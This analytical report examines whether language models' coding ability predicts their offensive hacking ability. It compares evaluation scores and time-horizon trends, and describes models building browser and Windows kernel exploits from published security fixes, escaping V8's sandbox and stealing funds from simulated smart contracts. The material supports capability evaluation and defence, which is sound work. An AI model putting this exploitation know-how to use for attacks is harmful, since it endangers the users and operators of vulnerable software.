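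A lack of exposure to security may also be quick to fix. The Maryland contestants had about ten years of programming experience on average, and most had taken only a few security courses before they broke each other's software. Nobody measured how well they could do this before the courses, so we don't know how much they improved. Still, a competent programmer plausibly needs much less time to learn basic hacking than a beginner does. If the same holds for models, a developer could release one that codes well but hacks badly, and somebody else could then teach it to hack.

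A lack of motive offers even less protection. The reviewers who overlooked the logged password mostly weren't thinking about security, and a short instruction raised the success rate from 3% to 46%. Anyone who uses a coding model can type such an instruction. The right-hand column of the table therefore better indicates what a model with similar knowledge could do, and the unprompted results make the link between programming and hacking look weaker than it is. A model that has learned to refuse hacking requests is more like a reviewer who wasn't thinking about security than one who lacked the knowledge to find the problem.

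Models also have more time than people. In the 2022 experiment, people were more likely to find the logged password if they spent longer on the review, and less likely if they had longer interruptions. In the contests, bigger teams found more security bugs, but Ruef and colleagues found no such benefit for building, which takes more coordination. An attacker can run many copies of a model and have each read a different file. With the same skill per attempt, a model might therefore find considerably more vulnerabilities than a person, even if the extra time and copies helped it less with building software.

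People may also carry skills from one task to another better than models do. A programmer who has fixed bugs for years has usually learned how computers run code, and can use that knowledge on an unfamiliar problem. A model may score well on programming tests partly because it was trained on hundreds of thousands of similar tasks, and models' skills are uneven in ways that people's usually aren't. A model's hacking may therefore improve less with its coding than the builders' advantage in the Maryland contests suggests.

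Most people in the contests and review experiments could already program competently, so differences in programming skill had little room to show an effect. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of which professional basketball players are best, because all of them are tall, although it matters a great deal for who becomes a professional. Language models vary more widely, from ones that can barely write a working function to ones that finish a day's engineering work. Programming skill could therefore correlate weakly with hacking skill among experienced developers but strongly across models.

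## Whether coding scores and hacking scores rise together across models

Testing whether models that are better at coding are also better at hacking requires coding and hacking scores for the same models, preferably from the same tester. Few such pairs are public. The best set comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with four others. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it.

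Two of the tests measure software engineering. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language. SWE-bench Verified is a public, 489-problem version of the bug-fixing test SWE-bench. Two other tests measure hacking. ExploitBench grades how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks. All scores are percentages.

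| Model | PortBench (software) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | ExploitBench (hacking) | CTF-Archive (hacking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 80.1 | 89.6 | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 60.7 | 87.1 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.8 | 73.6 | no score | 32 (estimated) |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7 | 75.3 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

The three American models at the top beat the two Chinese models on every test, and no model is good at coding but bad at hacking, or the reverse. This is the pattern we would expect if the two skills grow together.

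CAISI doesn't report a correlation between coding and hacking scores, but the table has enough data to calculate one. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. PortBench and ExploitBench correlate at 0.90 across the four models that took both. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to nearly 1, so the true relation could be anything from mildly negative to almost perfect. The correlation also depends a good deal on which tests are compared. Across all five models, CTF-Archive correlates at 0.97 with PortBench but only 0.68 with SWE-bench Verified.

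Comparisons between pairs of models show that coding and hacking scores are only loosely related. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 17 points at rewriting tools but by less than 3 at building exploits. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on PortBench, yet Mythos Preview was 16 points ahead on ExploitBench and 5 points behind on the capture-the-flag tasks.

GLM-5.2's coding and hacking scores also don't match. CAISI found that it hacked about as well as Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, but scored significantly lower on the private software test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that also tests models, got a similar result for hacking on short, self-contained tasks. On cyber ranges, however, AISI found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed the leaders by four months on short hacking tasks and by seven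 months on cyber ranges.

A model's scores on different hacking tests can differ even more than that. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench but didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20. Yet in one of ten attempts it took over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it. A single "hacking score" averages abilities that differ from one another about as much as some of them differ from coding.

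### Time horizons for software and for hacking

A longer record comes from time horizons, a measure that the research nonprofit METR devised for software tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. An 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. A three-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person three hours, which the model itself may finish much sooner.

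Peters (2025) was the first of several researchers to apply the method to hacking, using five existing collections of tasks in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. The firm Lyptus Research also applied it, working with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* provides a third set of figures and recalculates METR's software trend for comparison.

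| Source | Ability | Doubling time | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's data, recalculated by AISI | Software | 4.2 months since late 2024 | 80% |
| AISI | Hacking | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 80% |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months since 2024, 9.8 since 2019 | 50% |
| Peters | Hacking | About 5 months over five years | 50% |

The first two rows, which both leave out Mythos Preview, are the fairest comparison because they use the same standard and cover nearly the same period. At those rates, software horizons grow about sevenfold in a year and hacking horizons about sixfold. AISI also refitted its trend leaving out one model at a time and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range includes the software figure, so there is no detectable difference in pace.

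The last two rows are a reason not to read much into that agreement. Over broadly similar periods, Peters found hacking horizons doubling about twice as fast as Lyptus did. These two estimates of the same ability differ by more than AISI's estimates for hacking and software do. Peters's later post, *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), lists some weaknesses of the first study, including that each model got only one attempt at each task. In the first study, the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, while Lyptus put the best models of early 2026 at about three hours. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every couple of months, much faster than either study's own trend, so a large part of the jump must come from the change in method.

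The levels are even harder to compare than the rates, because a horizon depends on the tasks and on the people whose times serve as the yardstick. METR first put Opus 4.6's software horizon at 14.5 hours, as akimakimov (2026) recorded at the time in *AGI Progress Journal*, and the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives about 12. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to a set of machine learning problems, gives the same model a horizon of 38 hours. Lyptus put its hacking horizon at 3.2 hours, but that figure is on a different scale from METR's, so the roughly fourfold gap between them doesn't show how much better the model was at programming than at hacking.

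Comparing two models on the same pair of scales avoids this problem. In February 2026, METR estimated the software horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model for programmers, at 6.5 hours, about half that of Opus 4.6. On Lyptus's hacking tasks, the two models' horizons were almost the same, at 3.1 and 3.2 hours. The estimates for long tasks are rough and this is only one pair of models, but CAISI's table shows the same kind of mismatch.

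### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

The widest collection of hacking scores is the Cyber-ECI, which Epoch AI published in June 2026. It combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into one scale. Epoch AI's general method, which the Cyber-ECI modifies, assigns every test an S-shaped curve. In its basic form, the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

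where C is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the test, and a is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Fitting all the curves together places every model and every test on one scale. Epoch AI can then compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

Since early 2025, the best models' scores had risen roughly along a straight line. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had a score that the line predicted for around November, which put it about 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5). The Mythos Preview figure is for the version that Anthropic's partners received. An earlier internal version was about level with GPT-5.5, so pairing one version's coding score with the other's hacking score will misrepresent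 how the two skills are related.

Mythos Preview was probably less far ahead in software engineering than in hacking, though the two leads should have been about equal if hacking ability follows closely from software engineering skill. AISI found that including the model shortens the doubling time of METR's software horizons from 4.2 to 4.0 months. A model exactly on the trend would have left the figure unchanged, so Mythos Preview was ahead in software too, but not by much. If METR's earlier data consisted of ten models spread evenly over the period, adding one that was seven months ahead would have cut the doubling time to about 3.6 months. The actual change would correspond to a lead of about two months, or between one and three allowing for rounding.

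On AISI's own hacking tasks, by contrast, both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so AISI could not tell how far above the trend it was. CAISI's table also suggests that Mythos Preview had an advantage specific to exploits, since it was level with GPT-5.5 at rewriting tools. But it led by almost 9 points on SWE-bench Verified, so the size of the mismatch between hacking and software skill depends on which software test one trusts.

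An excess like this is evidence against a fixed relationship, in which a given gain in coding always brings the same gain in hacking, but it is compatible with a looser one. Building an exploit takes many steps that must all work, so a small gain in reliability can have a large effect. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes all of them in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes them in 36%. An ordinary improvement in writing and debugging code could therefore produce an unusually large jump in exploits, without any practice in hacking. That would fit Carlini and colleagues' statement that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and Epoch AI's finding that the advance was clear in exploit development but uncertain in vulnerability discovery, which depends less on a long chain of steps.

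Another possible explanation is the limits of METR's measurements. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points out that METR's collection has few very long tasks, and that the human times for many of them are guesses. If Mythos Preview was close to the top of what METR could measure, its lead in software may have been larger than measured.

### Why a high correlation proves little

CAISI's models also have scores on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Across the same four models, these scores have a 0.99 correlation with ExploitBench scores, higher than the correlation for either software test. As with virology and nuclear physics, both scores can rise just because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything.

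The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things move together once a third is held fixed. Write c for coding, h for hacking and t for release date. The partial correlation between coding and hacking, with date held fixed, is

r(c,h given t) = (r(c,h) − r(c,t) × r(h,t)) / √((1 − r(c,t)²) × (1 − r(h,t)²))

In an invented example, coding and hacking scores correlate at 0.90, coding correlates with release date at 0.90, and hacking correlates with release date at 0.85. The partial correlation between coding and hacking, controlling for release date, is then (0.90 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.85²)), or about 0.59. Among models released at the same time, better coders would still tend to be better hackers, but differences in coding would account for only about a third of the remaining differences in hacking (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

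The result is also very sensitive to its inputs. If the correlation between coding and hacking scores were 0.80 instead of 0.90, with everything else the same, the partial correlation would drop to 0.15. At 0.765, the partial correlation would be zero, even though the relation would still look strong from the two sets of scores alone. Too few models have both scores to tell these cases apart.

Adjusting for release date can also remove too little or too much of the link between coding and hacking scores. Two companies may release models in the same month after using very different amounts of computing power to train them, and the bigger model will probably be better at both coding and hacking. The adjustment leaves that difference in place. But if practice in coding is one reason models hack better every year, the adjustment also removes part of coding's real effect on hacking.

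Adjusting for agent skill is less straightforward than adjusting for computing power. Modern tests of coding and hacking both require a model to use tools, follow a plan for hours and recover from its own mistakes, so a model that gets better at these will score higher on both. A researcher who wants to know whether knowledge of programming helps with hacking should try to adjust for agent skill. The adjustment doesn't help a developer who wants to sell a coding agent that can't hack, because the agent needs these skills to do its job.

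### Ceilings, leaked answers and unequal conditions

Even a careful adjustment needs sound scores, and many of the available scores are unsound because tests quickly become too easy. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models reach top scores within months on tests that should have lasted years. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no existing public exploit test was hard enough to measure it. AISI could calculate time horizons for the newest models only by limiting them to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what they can do. Without the limit, they succeeded too often for the method to work.

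A ceiling on test scores can lower or raise a correlation. Among the strongest models, it reduces real differences in ability to a few points, so noise determines the ranking and the correlation falls. When older and newer models are analyzed together, a ceiling can raise the correlation. If every old model fails both tests and every new one passes both, the data form two clusters and the correlation is close to 1, whatever the relation is within each cluster.

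Models may also have seen the answers to public tests in training. CAISI quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.2 falls roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. On PortBench, whose tasks were never public, CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. Leaked answers may explain part of that gap, though PortBench also tests a narrower kind of work. If a developer trained a model heavily on tasks resembling public coding and hacking tests, both scores would rise, and the correlation between them would partly reflect test preparation.

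Testers also give models different amounts of help, such as larger token budgets. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens raised its hacking horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Its software horizon was 6.5 hours, so the model looks better at programming than hacking with the smaller budget, but better at hacking with the larger one.

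The number of attempts matters just as much. Most results in the Cyber-ECI count only the first try, but OpenAI reports whether a model gets through its cyber ranges at least once in 16 tries. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent try would score 20% by the first method and about 97% by the second. Epoch AI's fitted curves can partly correct for this difference by treating the more generous test as an easier one, but a simple table that puts a hacking score from 16 tries next to a coding score from one try makes no such correction.

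Refusals are a smaller concern in CAISI's figures because CAISI ran the ability tests on the American models with their external safeguards switched off, though the models' trained tendency to refuse remained. Any refusals would make the link between hacking and coding scores look weaker.

### Two models on the same base

Some of these problems shrink when two models differ only in their later training. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, comes close to this case. *GLM-5.3*, its developer's description, states that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement comes from what came after pretraining. Comparing the two therefore avoids the differences in size and pretraining data that complicate comparisons between companies.

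KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* gives coding and hacking scores side by side, and both rose. The last column converts each change into odds, the ratio of success to failure, because a ten-point change matters more near the ends of a scale than in the middle.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 2.4 times |
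| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line work) | 4.6 | 28.3 | 8.2 times |
| ExploitBench (exploit development) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 3.7 times |

Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says that it grew faster than expected as the company scaled up the later training. The hacking score rose most in raw points, but its gain in odds was between the gains on the two coding tests. These scores therefore don't clearly show that hacking improved faster than coding.

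Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity tasks, so the two gains may have separate causes, with coding tasks raising one score and security tasks the other. If Z.ai had added only coding practice, this would be some of the best evidence that coding and hacking scores rise together. Z.ai's surprise at the speed suggests some spillover from coding, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

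Independent tests have not settled whether coding and hacking scores rise together. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, and they cite a September CAISI assessment that ranks it as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. That assessment, like the one of Kimi K3, covers only hacking, so neither provides a coding score for comparison. Results from different tests again show an uneven profile. KrASIA reports that GLM-5.3 ranks second on FrontierSWE, a set of hard software projects, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it matches Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, where a model only has to trigger a known flaw, but trails well behind, at 54.4 against 78.0,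 on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a flaw into control of the machine.

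## Finding, exploiting and fixing flaws within one model

KrASIA reports that Z.ai considers its model GLM-5.3 better at reviewing code, finding flaws and confirming them than at deeper exploitation. Such a gap within one model may mean that some parts of hacking depend on coding skill much more than others.

### What each test counts as success

The main tests start and stop at different points in an attack, so a score of 50% on one doesn't mean the same as 50% on another.

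| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | A description of one of 1,507 past flaws | A crash that the patched version doesn't suffer |
| ExploitBench | One of 41 flaws in a browser engine, with its patch | Up to 16 capabilities, ending in arbitrary code execution |
| ExploitGym | One of 898 flaws, with an input that triggers it | Retrieving a protected secret by means of that flaw |
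| SCONE-bench | The code of a program that holds money | Simulated theft, usually counted in dollars |

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits the work of exploiting a flaw into 16 capabilities on five levels. All 41 flaws are in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model must first run the faulty code, and then trigger the flaw, so that V8 misbehaves in a way that the patched version doesn't. Next it must gain controlled ways to read or change V8's memory. V8 keeps that memory behind a sandbox, a barrier meant to contain such damage, so the model must then reach memory outside it. On the last level it takes control of what the program does next, up to arbitrary code execution. The automatic checks use random values that change in every run, so a model can't pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer.

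The headline score is the average share of the 16 capabilities that a model gains on each flaw. It can be misleading because a model earns credit without completing an exploit. The levels contain, in order, two, three, four, five and two capabilities. A model that fully triggered every flaw but got no further would score 31% (5 of 16), and one that gained every capability inside the sandbox but never left it would score 56% (9 of 16). Kimi K3 could therefore score 32% without achieving arbitrary code execution on any flaw. GLM-5.3's 54.4% could in principle come from a model that never leaves the sandbox, or from one that completes some exploits and fails early on other flaws.

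*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that controls everything else on the machine. The model gets two hours per flaw, normally with the standard defenses off. It gets no partial credit, and succeeds only if it retrieves a secret that only unauthorized code could reach and an AI judge agrees that it used the flaw it was given. Two AI judges were compared with two experts on 58 cases. One agreed with the experts every time and the other 56 times.

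SCONE-bench tests whether a model can both find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The original version has 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a spring 2026 update that used 12 thefts too recent to be in any of the models' training data. With eight tries per contract, Mythos Preview stole a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, and was the only one to exploit all 12. A dollar total gives a lot of weight to the contracts holding the most money, so missing one or two of them could account for most of that gap.

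CyberGym no longer separates the best models. eWeek reports scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that unclear instructions lowered the scores further. The scores show that all three models can trigger known flaws, but the small gaps between them are weak evidence of which does it best.

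### From a crash to control

ExploitBench shows where models get stuck. The table covers six of the nine models and gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a given level at least once in three tries.

| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained a capability inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
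| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model could reach the faulty code on nearly every flaw. Lee and Brumley treat this as a minimum, because it mostly requires reading the patch. Even Haiku 4.5, a small model, reached the faulty code 40 times, but it triggered only five flaws. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 flaws in the standard setup and on 16 when the test program sent it reminders and encouragement. Cheng and colleagues count 21 different flaws across the two setups. GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution on one flaw, and only when it worked inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool for programmers.

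The comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is the most informative, because they scored almost the same on PortBench, CAISI's private test of how well models rewrite software. They differed greatly in the stages of exploitation that least resemble ordinary debugging. Mythos Preview gained some capability inside the sandbox on 35 of the 37 flaws it triggered, and GPT-5.5 on 13 of 27. Mythos Preview then got past the sandbox on 21 of those 35 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on 2 of its 13.

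A small advantage in reliability could still explain some of this, since each level takes many steps and errors add up. But models did not usually get stuck because they ran out of turns. Each had 300, a turn being one round of thinking and one tool use, and Lee and Brumley found that failed runs stopped with widely varying numbers left. The kind of flaw also mattered for most models. They did best on flaws where the faulty logic sits in one place, and gained no capability inside the sandbox from flaws in V8's compiler, which require working out how several optimization stages interact. Mythos Preview completed exploits for both kinds.

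Scores on ExploitGym were equally uneven. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model two months before Mythos Preview, succeeded on 15.

The newer Opus 4.7 did worse still, with seven. In transcripts, it often decided early that a flaw was impossible to exploit. It spent an average of 14 minutes per flaw, while Opus 4.6 spent 67. More time would not have helped Opus 4.6 much, though. In a six-hour version of the test, it made almost all its progress in the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still completing new exploits well after the second hour. Developers also want coding agents to stay productive for hours, so some of Mythos Preview's lead probably comes from a skill that hacking and software engineering share.

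When Wang and colleagues reran the successful attacks with standard protections turned on, only three of the seven models still had any successes. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120 and GPT-5.4 on 3 of 54. The other four models had exploited 38 flaws between them without the protections, but none with them. Even among the strongest models, exploit development isn't a single ability. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws in the Linux kernel, compared with 12 for Mythos Preview, and exploited 26 flaws that no other model did.

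The spring 2026 results came during a period of rapid improvement. According to Cheng and colleagues, the strongest models in February could barely develop exploits even with most defenses off. By August Mythos 5 had scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, where CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%. On 5 November OpenAI announced a specialized model in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports the company's figure of 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for the model's predecessor. Mythos Preview's 157 successes on ExploitGym come to 17%, though time limits and other test conditions may have changed. If OpenAI used the original 898 flaws, and only an estimated 60% to 70% of them can be exploited at all, its model exploited about three quarters of the exploitable ones.

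OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Cyber on a large set of Linux flaws. It reproduced 1,724 and built working exploits for 948 of them (55%). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same equipment. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI tuned for security work, so these results show how good a model can get at exploitation but not how much of that ability came from coding skill. The general models have also improved at whole attacks. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult cyber range AISI had built.

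### Finding flaws took less of a leap

Models were good at finding vulnerabilities before they were good at exploiting them. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox within two weeks, according to *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). The same model exploited only 15 of the 898 flaws in ExploitGym.

GLM-5.2 had a similar imbalance. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites tests by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep in which the model performed on par with leading American models at investigating security problems and discovering vulnerabilities. But in CAISI's tests, its ExploitBench score was less than half Mythos Preview's.

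Even small models may be able to do part of this work. Epoch AI reports a claim from the startup AISLE that some small open models can recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased as Mythos Preview's discoveries. But recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it if somebody has already narrowed down where to look. A model that spots a missing length check in one function may still miss it in a million lines of code, or report it along with a thousand false alarms. AISLE's claim is good evidence that small models have the necessary knowledge, but weaker evidence that they could replace Mythos Preview in a search of a whole project.

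The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were able to compare Mythos Preview with older tools. Epoch AI describes curl as one of the most heavily audited projects in the world, and several AI scanners had reportedly checked it already. Mythos Preview reported one real vulnerability, of low severity, and four false positives. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

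Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good. That is plausible, but curl is a poor test for comparing strong models. If years of auditing have left almost no flaws in its code, an excellent model and a good one will both find very few.

Firefox's developers were much more impressed. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as the best human security researchers. It had found no type of vulnerability that people could find and the model couldn't, and had seen no bug that an elite researcher couldn't have found.

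The number of vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview does not show how much better it was than older models. Fasano and colleagues report that partners in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to the model, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Across 21 organizations, Epoch AI counted 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

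Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lies mostly in fewer false positives and better judgment of which flaws are serious. A commentary also titled *GLM-5.3* cites an example from the CyberGym paper, in which people checked 759 crashes by hand and confirmed only nine new vulnerabilities. Fewer false positives can matter a lot to a team doing this work, because it may give up long before it has checked every report.

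Mythos Preview produces fewer false alarms partly because it can build exploits. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how much damage it can do. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, two of the partners, found that the model could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix first. Removing a model's ability to develop exploits would therefore make it somewhat worse at defensive work, even if it could still read code and spot weaknesses.

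Models also find other flaws while trying to exploit the one they were given. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but in 69 of those it used a different flaw from the one it was given. GPT-5.5 retrieved it in 210 tasks and used a different flaw in 90 of them. Usually the model noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the original. Occasionally it concluded that the original wouldn't work and searched the program for another. A model that is good at finding flaws can therefore make up for some weakness in exploiting them by choosing easier ones.

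In all these examples, the model had the source code or at least a copy of the program. Attackers of websites often have neither. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports a test in which models attacked 100 private practice websites and web services without source code or hints. The best of 31 model configurations solved 22. Each target required a chain of four steps, so the low scores reflect exploitation as well as discovery. BB Arena also sells practice targets for AI training, so it has an interest in showing that models need more of them. Still, the result suggests that a model good at reading code may not be equally good at probing a system from outside.

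### Turning published fixes into attacks

Giving a model the patch for a flaw tests exploitation separately from discovery, because the patch shows where the flaw was. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, with the company's safeguards turned off. Each model had three tries to produce a crash and three more to turn that crash into arbitrary code execution. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 flaws and exploits for eight, while Opus 4.8 produced crashes for 11 and exploits for two.

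The difference was even clearer on 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to work from the compiled programs before and after the fix. Opus 4.8 crashed Windows with 15 of the flaws and Mythos Preview with 18. Mythos Preview then used eight of them to take complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Opus 4.8 never took complete control. In several tries it built most of the necessary pieces but could not connect them.

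Having to reverse-engineer code didn't hold these models back much at the crash stage. They crashed Windows at least as often as the Firefox engine, for which they had the source code of the fix. But the researchers helped by supplying a reconstruction of the Windows program's code and a list of the changed functions. Connecting the pieces of an exploit was much harder for Opus 4.8 than understanding the compiled code.

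Xiao and colleagues tested Firefox's engine on its own, and Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to attack the whole browser. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry gave the model fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a malicious web page was enough to let the attacker read files on a user's computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

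The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment to run them in. An attacker could reuse such an environment, so later attacks would be cheap, but a beginner could not have started with $1,000. On the most recent versions, the attack relied on a second, unpublished vulnerability as well as the published fix. Epoch AI reported the second vulnerability to Mozilla, which fixed it in the next release.

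A similar effort against Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded. Still, with about the same budget for each browser, GLM-5.3 broke Firefox six times and never broke Chrome, so a score for "exploit development" means little unless the target is named. GLM-5.3 had also practiced security tasks in training, so its success against Firefox isn't evidence of what coding practice does by itself.

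### Repair and secure code

Fixing a known flaw is part of software engineering, and a computer can check much of the result. Alibaba trained its coding model on repair tasks that were checked this way. Anthropic has researched "patching agents", which write fixes for bugs and then check them. The ability to fix flaws should follow coding skill more closely than any other security skill does.

Testing that expectation requires the same model to attack and repair the same software. Lee and Brumley describe one such test, BountyBench, which has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching 40 web application flaws for which companies had offered rewards. DARPA, the US defense research agency, used a related idea in its AI Cyber Challenge, where competing teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open source software.

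Comparing scores for attack and repair takes care. A model that must detect a flaw has to search a whole program, while a model that must patch one may be told exactly where it is. In that case, a higher score for patching would reflect an easier starting point, and not necessarily more skill at defense. A patch can also pass the check without being a good fix. For example, cutting long names short in the earlier `greet` function would stop the crash but could create a new flaw.

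Most security tests measure how well models attack. Of the roughly fifteen that Epoch AI combined into its Cyber-ECI, only one is explicitly about defense, and it has models write rules for detecting intruders rather than repair code. A developer who looks only at the usual security scores could easily conclude that a model has become more dangerous without noticing how much more useful it has become to defenders.

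Writing secure code is a different skill from repairing a flaw that someone has pointed out. Wang and colleagues treat it as separate from exploitation and list several tests of it, including BaxBench, SecRepoBench and SecureAgentBench. There is good reason to expect secure coding to lag behind general coding, because the tests used to reward coding models in training rarely include an attacker. The web shop with the guessable invoice addresses, for example, could pass every test its developers wrote.

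A model might recognize a flaw immediately when asked to look for one and still write the same flaw when asked only for a working login page, much as the human reviewers overlooked a logged password until somebody mentioned security. Writing secure code would then depend on habits and instructions as much as on knowledge, so insecure code from a model is weak evidence that the model can't hack.

### Which abilities keep pace with coding

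Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview have scores for both kinds of work. The software scores here come from CAISI and the rest from Xiao and colleagues. The last column gives the change in odds, as in the comparison of GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3.

| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 87.1% | 89.6% | 1.3 times |
| PortBench (software) | 60.7% | 80.1% | 2.6 times |
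| Crashing Firefox's engine | 11 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 2.2 times |
| Crashing Windows | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 2.4 times |
| Exploiting Firefox's engine | 2 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 6.4 times |
| Exploiting Windows | 0 of 21 | 8 of 21 | No finite figure |

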